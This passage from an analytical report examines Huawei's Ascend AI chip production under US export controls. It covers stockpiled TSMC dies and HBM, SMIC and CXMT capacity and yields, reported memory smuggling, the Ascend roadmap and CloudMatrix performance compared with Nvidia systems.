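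The rule also gave chip designers a transition period, during which a designer that had applied for BIS approval could count as "authorized" for 180 days while it waited. These designers had to report quarterly, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. In April 2026, BIS (2026) extended the application deadline to the end of the year.

More fundamentally, it was unclear whether the foundry rule was still in force. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement first introduced in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The Select Committee believed that TSMC and other foundries were still following the foundry rule, but warned that they could decide it no longer applied to unpackaged dies they shipped to designers outside China. That would have reopened the route for front companies.

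BIS dealt with this in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also left foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that BIS sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in third countries.

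The stricter checks disrupt ordinary trade. Within days, TSMC reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese designers. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) warns that the pause could affect chips for phones, televisions and cars. Many of these chips use processes about a decade old.

In September 2025, eight months after the foundry rule, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches from TSMC. They also thought TSMC had made a data-centre processor for Huawei on its 5-nanometre process. Both parts go into the systems that connect Ascends, though neither is an AI chip. Buying them from TSMC leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend dies.

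### The memory stockpile

Huawei got most of its high-bandwidth memory before US export controls covered it. BIS announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and published them in the Federal Register three days later as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Companies had until 31 December to comply.

Samsung sold as much as it could in the month between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate that it supplied China with 11.4 million memory stacks in all, including 7 million in that month. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million. Chinese customers bought the memory and passed much of it to Huawei.

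A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each. The 7 million stacks were therefore enough for 875,000 chips, more than all the Ascends that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship the following year. The exact timing is uncertain, because Patel and colleagues also describe the rush as lasting a whole quarter.

Any gap between announcing a control and enforcing it encourages stockpiling, because buyers know the parts will soon be scarce and sellers know they are about to lose a customer. Samsung had a particular reason to sell, since it had largely failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips. HBM is also easy to store, as the bare silicon in 13 million stacks would take up roughly a cubic metre. Those stacks would cost about $3.1 billion at $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch assumes for smuggled memory.

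Governments allow such gaps so that companies can check their contracts and deal with goods already on the way. The gaps can be shorter, as when BIS filed its November 2026 rule three days before it took effect, with a separate 30-day allowance for certain shipments already in transit. But a shorter gap wouldn't have prevented all of the stockpiling in 2024, because officials and the press had been discussing the memory controls for months before BIS announced them.

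Some memory continued to reach China afterwards. Patel and colleagues say that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, used the exemption for packaged memory to supply HBM attached to non-functional chips. They think the trade stopped after they exposed it. Based on unusual jumps in the two companies' revenue, Epoch estimates that smuggled HBM could have been enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025, but calls the estimate highly speculative.

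### Inside the 910C

A year after its 910B discovery, TechInsights took apart several samples of the 910C. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TSMC made the logic dies and that the memory was an older type of HBM. TechInsights found parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

A teardown is strong evidence of who made the dies in the chips examined, because manufacturers' processes leave physical differences visible under a microscope. It can't show what share of all 910Cs had TSMC dies, since Huawei might have used up its TSMC dies in one batch and switched to SMIC's in the next.

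### How many Ascends did Huawei make?

Published estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four.

| Source | Date of estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials, cited by the House Select Committee on China | 2025 | AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 | At most about 200,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Ascends shipped in 2024 | 507,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Ascends shipped in 2025 (projected) | 805,000 |
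| Epoch AI | 2026 | Ascends produced in 2025 | 800,000 |

The stockpile of TSMC dies is large enough to explain the whole gap for 2025. Patel and colleagues expected 653,000 of the 805,000 chips to be 910Cs, with two dies each. If the rest were 910Bs, with one die each, Huawei needed about 1.46 million dies. If the officials meant only chips with SMIC dies, and all 200,000 were 910Cs, SMIC would have supplied 400,000 dies and the stockpile the other 1.06 million, or about 1.3 million if a fifth of packages failed. Even the higher figure is less than half the number of dies TSMC had made.

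But the officials' figure can't refer to chips made entirely in China. The Select Committee says the country had virtually no domestic supply of HBM, so the number of such chips would have been close to zero. The officials may have counted chips with foreign memory but excluded those with foreign dies, or they may have underestimated Huawei.

Sources also disagree about how many dies SMIC could make. Patel and colleagues thought it could make enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is about 2.5 million dies, six times what 200,000 910Cs would need, and is the main reason they rejected the official figure. Their numbers are not entirely consistent, because elsewhere they say Huawei could have made 1.175 million chips that year with unlimited memory, not the roughly 1.5 million implied here.

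Differences in counting matter less here, although they can easily mislead. The same 805,000 packages contain 1.46 million dies, so counting dies makes Huawei's output look almost twice as large. Counting production instead of shipments moves some chips from one year to the next, but can't account for a gap of 600,000.

Epoch's 800,000 is close to SemiAnalysis's projection, but it isn't fully independent. Both use a figure of 13 million HBM stacks, from which Epoch works out how much memory Huawei had left at the end of 2025:

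1. If 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, it had about 166 million gigabytes.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. These contain about 97 million gigabytes. Epoch assumes that one package in five fails, so making them used up about 122 million.
3. That left about 45 million gigabytes, enough for another 280,000 910Cs at the same failure rate.

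The calculation shows that Huawei could have made 800,000 chips with the memory it is thought to have had. It doesn't show that it did, because Epoch used the number of chips as an input. Still, about 800,000 is a better estimate of how many Ascends Huawei finished in 2025 than the official ceiling. The ceiling is useful only as a possible guide to what SMIC could contribute, and it may be too low even for that.

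### Self-sufficiency

On SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei could have made every Ascend chip it shipped in 2024 and 2025 using only dies from TSMC. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, Huawei needed just under 2 million dies for the two years, or about 2.5 million allowing for packaging failures, and TSMC had made 2.9 million. Huawei almost certainly used some SMIC dies, since Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until about the middle of 2026. But its sales in those years are very weak evidence of how many dies SMIC could make, and no evidence of whether China could make HBM.

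Those sales don't prove that the controls pushed China into making its own chips, because they largely involved chips that got around the controls. Huawei's output also won't necessarily collapse when the stockpiles run out. The stockpiles gave SMIC about two years to improve, during which Huawei kept its customers and programmers who might have gone back to Nvidia kept working on Ascend software.

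The memory control may have reduced Huawei's output even while the stockpile lasted. If Patel and colleagues are right that Huawei could have made 1.175 million chips in 2025 with unlimited memory, the shortage lowered its output by 370,000 chips, or almost a third. Epoch calculates that Huawei had enough memory left for 280,000 more chips, which casts some doubt on whether it was short of memory yet. But Huawei may have been rationing its stock until Chinese memory makers could supply more.

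## Huawei's domestic production and its limits

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpiles of foreign dies and memory in 2026. After that, its output will depend on what Chinese factories can make and what smugglers can bring in.

SMIC makes the logic dies for Ascend chips, a memory manufacturer makes the memory dies on separate wafers, and a packaging company joins the two. US controls restrict logic and memory production much more than packaging.

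### Printing 7-nanometre dies without EUV

Chip factories print circuits with light. A machine called a scanner shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath. The closest spacing of lines that one exposure can print is roughly:

spacing = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ aperture

The aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process but can't go much below 0.28. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 80 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light and have an aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 23 nanometres, though in practice it is nearer 30. The finest metal lines on a 7-nanometre chip are about 40 nanometres apart, so an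 EUV scanner can print them in one exposure but a DUV scanner can't.

ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV scanners. The House Select Committee on China says that the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to keep the scanners out of China, and that the policy has held.

SMIC gets around the DUV limit by patterning the same layer several times. It can print every other line with one mask and the lines in between with a second. It can also print widely spaced lines, coat their sides with another material and remove the originals, which leaves two thin lines in place of each thick one.

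Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. A scanner that exposes 270 wafers an hour finishes 90 if the layer needs three exposures, and the extra exposures also require more etching and coating machines. SMIC doesn't publish how much this adds to the cost of a wafer. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to make from the start of the wafer, against three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. A wafer that SMIC starts in May therefore yields finished chips the following January, so most of the capacity it adds in 2026 can't increase that year's output. Engineers also wait longer to learn whether a change to the process has worked.

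SMIC's results are still better than many people expected. Its newest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. Shilov (2026) reports in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* that this density is comparable to that of N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process, but that N+3 is slower and less efficient than modern processes. The analysis came from a SemiAnalysis teardown, according to Design & Reuse's *SemiAnalysis teardown shows SMIC's N+3 node matches Intel's 18A in metal pitch*.

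Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P process, which fits 224 million transistors in the same area, twice as many as SMIC's process. Epoch AI expects both companies to improve and TSMC to keep its twofold lead through 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise density by only about 20%.

### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

A single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the yield is:

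Y = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. SMIC doesn't publish its defect density. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it is 0.2 per square centimetre:

- 665 mm² (a die of the 910C): exp(−6.65 × 0.2) = exp(−1.33) ≈ 26%
- 400 mm² (a die of the 950): exp(−4.00 × 0.2) = exp(−0.80) ≈ 45%

A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies, of which about 21 would work, or about 143 of the smaller ones, of which about 64 would work. Each 910C uses two of the larger logic dies and each 950 uses two of the smaller, so one wafer is enough for about ten 910Cs or thirty-two 950s.

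The 950's smaller dies make it slower than the 910C, at about 0.5 H100e per chip compared with about 0.8. But a wafer of 950 dies provides about 16 H100e, twice as much as a wafer of 910C dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies because of yield, since it got many of its 910C dies from TSMC and has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950.

There would be little reason to shrink the die on a mature process. At 0.05 defects per square centimetre, roughly what TSMC's yield on the Sophgo dies implies, the two yields would be 72% and 82%. Actual yields may be higher than the formula predicts, because defects cluster and a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

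Tom's Hardware rates the 950 as faster than an H100, which is hard to reconcile with 0.5 H100e. The difference probably comes from numerical precision. At 8 bits, the H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second and the 950 does about 1,000 trillion. The 950 reaches 2,000 trillion only at 4 bits.

### Can SMIC make enough logic dies?

Epoch's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. They need 2.14 million working dies, or about 2.7 million if a fifth of packages fail. At 64 working dies a wafer, SMIC would have to process about 3,500 wafers a month. (This leaves out the 910Cs, some of which can use leftover TSMC dies.)

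In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. On those figures, the Ascend 950 would need less than a tenth of that capacity, so they forecast that the supply of logic chips would stop limiting Ascend production.

Other figures suggest much less capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It also puts total capacity at 22 nanometres and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than chip design. That may be true of the industry as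 a whole even if Huawei has enough wafers, because Huawei may get priority over smaller designers.

The number of wafers needed also depends on yield. At a defect density of 0.5 per square centimetre, only 14% of the 950's dies would work, and making the same number of chips would take about 11,500 wafers a month, more than half of a capacity of 20,000. SMIC also makes the processors for Huawei's phones. Phone processors have much smaller dies and therefore better yields, and Patel and colleagues say they made better business sense for SMIC than Ascends did.

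SMIC's reported results don't show how many AI processors it makes, because they cover the whole company, including its many older production lines. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter. The "AI-related" products that SMIC's co-chief executive named were power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers, not AI processors.

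Huawei is also building its own chip factories. According to Patel and colleagues, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, up from almost no purchases in 2022. They cite reports suggesting that these factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. But in September 2025, SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume domestic chips. Chips take eight months to produce, so a factory that opened in mid-2026 would finish almost none that year.

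### Why memory is the tightest limit

To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a factory etches vertical holes through memory dies, fills them with copper, grinds the dies thin and stacks eight or more of them. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer has a 96% chance of success, about 72% of eight-layer stacks work (0.96⁸), but if the chance falls to 84%, only about 25% do.

In late October 2026 the Chinese memory maker CXMT was preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Reuters also put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at the market leader, South Korea's SK Hynix. In tests, its HBM3E performed closer to the previous generation, HBM3. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had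 reported that CXMT was already making small quantities. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

Reuters says CXMT is starting production, even though it has to throw away or rework three-quarters of its output, because Chinese chipmakers are so short of memory. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs increased. Huawei raised the price of one model, the 950DT, by 60% and blamed a tight supply of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei still cannot meet demand at these higher prices, so more Nvidia sales in 2026 would probably have displaced few Ascends.

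Huawei responded to the memory shortage by making two versions of the 950 with the same logic dies. The 950DT needs HBM and has 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, while the 950PR has 1.6. Tom's Hardware describes the 950PR's memory as HBM that Huawei developed with CXMT, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch bases this partly on an image that appears to show the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

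As with the H20, memory bandwidth matters far more for generating answers than for processing prompts. With a 70-gigabyte model and one user, the 950PR can generate about 23 tokens a second and the 950DT 57, but both should process prompts at about the same speed. Huawei can use 950PRs for prompts and keep its scarce HBM for chips that generate answers.

### How many Ascends in 2026?

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the number of chips each source of memory could support. It published the number of chips and the total computing power, and the other figures follow from each chip's speed.

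| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM left in the stockpile | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Over the same year, Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips, each on average about 15% as fast, for a total of just under 4% of Nvidia's computing power. At the extremes of Epoch's ranges, this figure is at most 6%.

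The number of Huawei chips rises by nearly 90% from 2025, but their combined computing power rises by only about half, because the 950 is slower than the 910C it replaces.

Epoch notes that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because half of Epoch's total, the 750,000 950PRs, is itself a reported Huawei target.

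Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on Epoch's total. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If the 2025 revenue came from about 800,000 chips, each brought in around $9,400, and $12 billion would buy about 1.3 million at that price. Prices and the mix of models have changed since, so this shows only that Epoch's total is plausible. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that customers have installed more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes. At 384 chips each, that would be at least 384,000 910Cs, which is consistent with Epoch's estimate that Huawei had made 610,000 by the end of 2025.

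A year before Epoch, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make only about 300,000 Ascends in 2026 without new foreign memory, but more than 5 million if memory were unlimited. Their estimate for Chinese HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, is close to Epoch's. The forecasts differ mostly because of two other sources of memory. Epoch counts 750,000 chips with slower memory, which Patel and colleagues dismissed as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. Epoch also thinks Huawei had enough foreign HBM left for 430,000 910Cs, while Patel and colleagues expected that supply to run out by the end of 2025.

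Epoch's figure for Chinese HBM is very sensitive to timing. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. It assumes CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year and that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These two assumptions cut the estimate by a factor of four. Without them, the estimate would be enough Chinese memory for Huawei to make nearly a million 950DTs.

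The actual number matters to Huawei's customers. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia. That would be half of Epoch's estimate for the year.

### Chinese and smuggled memory to 2030

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch assumes that CXMT increases its HBM production to 100,000 wafers a month in 2028 and that Huawei gets about two-thirds of that HBM. Huawei would then make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s that year, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

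The reasons for the gap change over time. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 it has only 11 times as much memory but gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, or about 100 times as much in total. If CXMT expands as planned, slow chips will hold Huawei back about as much as the shortage of memory does.

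These ratios understate China's own production because they leave out the 950PR. Adding the 750,000 950PRs raises Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese memory from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to about 2%. Huawei's share is also higher when measured by memory bandwidth, with Epoch putting the share with Chinese HBM at 3.2% in 2028.

Smuggling could add to Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to a report by The Information, relayed in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will rely largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. One smuggler uses the same exemption for packaged memory that CoAsia and Faraday reportedly used. His company designs processors too weak for data centres, and packaging firms in Asia attach HBM to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong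 to the mainland in luggage and cars, and workshops then heat them to remove the memory, which cracks many of the stacks. The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no figures for how much memory is smuggled.

A broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. A 950DT uses four stacks, so at that price its memory would cost about $16,000, most of the $20,000 that Epoch assumes for the whole chip. The controls haven't stopped the trade in HBM3E, but they seem to have made it very expensive.

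Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories, its output would rise to 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch considers this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte. At $4,000 for a stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, it would cost between $300 billion and $450 billion.

Epoch's most optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30% of them to HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. This would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's production in 2028 and more than half of its production in 2026. The estimate also depends on guesses about the speed and memory of a chip for which Huawei has published no specifications.

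### Gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools

These forecasts depend on how much equipment Chinese factories can buy. The ban on EUV scanners covers all of China, but the controls on many less advanced tools cover only certain factories. A factory that makes older chips is allowed to buy tools that are banned for advanced factories, although the same tool can often make both kinds of chip. ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV scanner, can make 7-nanometre chips, and Patel and colleagues say China can buy it, even for some SMIC sites.

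Chinese companies have used gaps in the controls to buy foreign chipmaking tools. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on China, and the country spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from major foreign toolmakers. Controls on individual factories can also come too late, because a factory may have all the tools it needs by the time officials agree that it is advanced. Huali Microelectronics, for example, was reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai but was not on the Entity List when the committee wrote its report.

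Differences between countries' export controls leave another gap. Washington usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its controls on chipmaking tools and expects their governments to impose similar rules. Patel and colleagues say that those governments often act six months later or never. Chinese buyers place rush orders in the meantime, so American toolmakers lose sales while Chinese factories still get the tools.

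Memory factories benefit from similar gaps in the export controls. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, but it was still not on the list in September 2025. The rules restrict the newest machines for bonding HBM layers, but older machines can do the same job more slowly. Japanese suppliers can still sell the machines that etch the vertical holes through those layers.

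Chipmaking tools also need parts, repairs and software for years after their sale. The House Select Committee on China cites a Financial Times report that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML scanners with second-hand parts and help from outside engineers. American officials need China's permission to check where a tool is, which can take weeks or months. The committee recommends the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict key tools throughout China and ban servicing controlled tools in advanced Chinese factories.

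These gaps help SMIC and CXMT produce more, but none gives SMIC an EUV scanner. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, a scanner has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with extremely precise mirrors. A factory also needs it to run reliably day and night. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced scanners until after 2030.

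### Huawei's roadmap and stacked logic

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation:

| Year | Chip | SMIC process (Epoch's expectation) | 4-bit operations per second (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950 | N+3 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | Ascend 960 | N+3 | 4,000 |
| 2028 | Ascend 970 | Probably N+4 | 8,000 |
| 2029 | Ascend 980 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2030 | Ascend 990 | Unknown; first with stacked logic | Unknown |

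Because the 960 uses the same process as the 950, most of its extra speed has to come from more silicon. At the 950's speed per square millimetre, a 960 would need about 1,600 square millimetres, or four dies of the present size. With 20% more transistors per square millimetre, a 970 would need about 2,700 square millimetres, or nearly seven dies. Each chip would use two to three times as much of SMIC's output as a 950, and one packaging failure would waste more good dies. Even if Huawei succeeds, the 970 would only come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived four years earlier.

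In September 2026 Huawei brought part of this schedule forward. It split the 960 into two versions and said the training version would arrive three quarters early, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei also admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) likewise puts the change at nine months. Epoch had expected large 960 systems at the end of 2027, so the training version could come early that year, before CXMT is likely to make much HBM3E. That would explain why Huawei reportedly wants Korean memory for the 960DT.

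Huawei is also designing its own HBM. A draft programme for a chip conference in February 2027 lists a paper on it, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). But the design won't solve the shortage unless a Chinese factory can make it in volume.

For the longer term, Huawei is relying on a technique it calls LogicFolding. It stacks one layer of logic on another and joins them with tiny copper contacts, which fits more transistors in the same area without shrinking them and shortens the distance signals travel. Huawei started with a phone chip in 2026 and reports 54% higher density, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the last two figures come from different settings, so the chip can't achieve both at once.

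Joining two dies is much easier for a phone chip than for an AI chip. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, the yield formula gives a yield of only about 12% for 800-square-millimetre AI dies made on the same process. If Huawei joined untested dies, about half of the phone pairs would work, compared with 1% of the AI pairs. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and joining only good ones. It would still have to align them precisely and remove hundreds of watts of heat from the AI chip, compared with about 10 watts in a phone.

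US controls do little to stop this work. The machines that join the layers are mostly unrestricted, but those that fill the vertical connections with copper are restricted. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonding machine, made 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Some of the machines it sold there may be for memory or for companies other than Huawei.

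Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Nvidia will reportedly stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, two years before the first stacked Ascend, using a 1.6-nanometre process. Two layers made on that process would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times the 137 million that Epoch expects from a single layer on SMIC's N+4.

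## How Ascend chips perform in use

Comparisons of Huawei's output with Nvidia's are mostly based on peak arithmetic speed, which no chip reaches in real use. How much of that speed a user gets depends on memory, the links between chips, software and how often the hardware fails.

### From peak speed to useful speed

Engineers call this share model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. For training it is roughly:

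MFU = 6 × active parameters × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

The formula counts active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts. They divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token.

MFU on the same chip varies widely with the size of the model. *TurboGR* (2026), a paper on training recommender systems, reports that Ascend 910Bs reached 0.43% of their peak with a model of 170,000 parameters and 39.34% with one of 202 million. A very small model requires too little arithmetic between data transfers to keep the chips busy.

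When Ascend chips run below their peak speed, it is mostly because they are waiting for memory or for each other. The arithmetic units are rarely the problem. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that large 8-bit matrix multiplications ran at 77% to 83% of peak on one die of Huawei's 910C.

Breakdowns and software affect the performance of Nvidia chips too. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a training run on Nvidia B300s reached 21% of peak performance in steady operation, but 18% when the slow periods after restarts were included. Epoch AI cites a test in which an Nvidia rack generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

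### Joining 384 chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Sources report that each chip can send between 350 and 400 gigabytes a second to the others. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth drops by less than 3% when data crosses from one server to another.

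Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives these estimates by SemiAnalysis:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
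| Total link bandwidth (TB/s) | 134 | 65 | 2.1 |
| Electricity (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

The 16-bit comparison favours Huawei. Both companies' chips run roughly twice as fast at 8 bits, but Nvidia's double their speed again at 4 bits, which the 910C does not support. With each system at its fastest precision, Nvidia's rack performs about 720 quadrillion operations a second and Huawei's system about 580 quadrillion.

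The CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's rack for each 16-bit operation, but this adds little to its owner's costs. Running it at 559 kilowatts for a year takes about 4,900 megawatt-hours. At $56 per megawatt-hour, a price that Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions in 2025, the bill would be about $274,000. The 384 chips alone would cost around $3.6 million at the roughly $9,400 that Huawei seems to have earned per Ascend that year. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate that the system draws 4.1 times as much power in total as Nvidia's rack, but they argue that China has plenty of electricity and is short of silicon.

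However, the design needs about 3.2 times as many chips as Nvidia's to reach the same 16-bit speed. Linking the chips makes large jobs practical but doesn't add to China's total computing power. The system also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert signals between electricity and light. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production, because it cost too much, used too much power and was too unreliable.

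### Why 8,192 chips cannot all talk at full speed

In the CloudMatrix, each switch in the upper layer of the network has 48 ports, one for each server, and each server holds eight chips. The network is therefore full at 384 chips. A larger one needs more layers of switches or switches with more ports.

To guarantee full speed between all chips, a network must let half of them send to the other half at once. Nvidia's system has 72 chips that can each send 0.9 terabytes a second, so its network must carry 36 × 0.9 ≈ 32 terabytes a second between the halves. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has 8,192 chips with links of about 1 terabyte a second, so its network would have to carry about 4,100 terabytes a second. This would take a very large number of switches and optical links.

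According to Epoch AI, which lists the system for the last quarter of 2026, Huawei has designed it as a hierarchy. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups make up the whole system. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, while distant ones share links that can become congested. Each chip can put data into the network at 1 terabyte a second, but Huawei has not published the speed across the middle of the network or between distant chips, so outsiders cannot tell how well the whole system will work. Nvidia's customers also face a steep drop in speed, but they know that it occurs at the edge of the rack, where the rate falls from 900 gigabytes a second to 100.

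Jobs that keep most of their traffic local will be affected least. A company serving many users can run a separate copy of a model in each rack, with almost no traffic between racks. Engineers can also arrange a training run so that the chips exchanging the most data are close together.

Mixture-of-experts models may also run well on Ascend chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its latest main model, calculates that each gigabyte a second of link speed can support about 6.1 trillion operations a second in the model's expert layers, if the software transfers data while the chips are computing. An Ascend 950 doing 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second would therefore need about 163 gigabytes a second, a sixth of its nominal link speed. Traffic between distant chips could slow down considerably before the chips had to wait for data. The calculation ignores the delay before each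 message arrives, which can matter more than bandwidth when messages are small.

### Huawei's test of running DeepSeek-R1

Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, ran the 671-billion-parameter R1 on 256 of a CloudMatrix's 384 chips. They used 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers, and compared the speed per chip with results that others had published for Nvidia chips:

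| Chip and source of result | Prompt tokens per second | Generated tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 910C, Huawei's test | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, SGLang (open-source serving software) | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's public service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's own benchmark | 7,839 | 2,325 |

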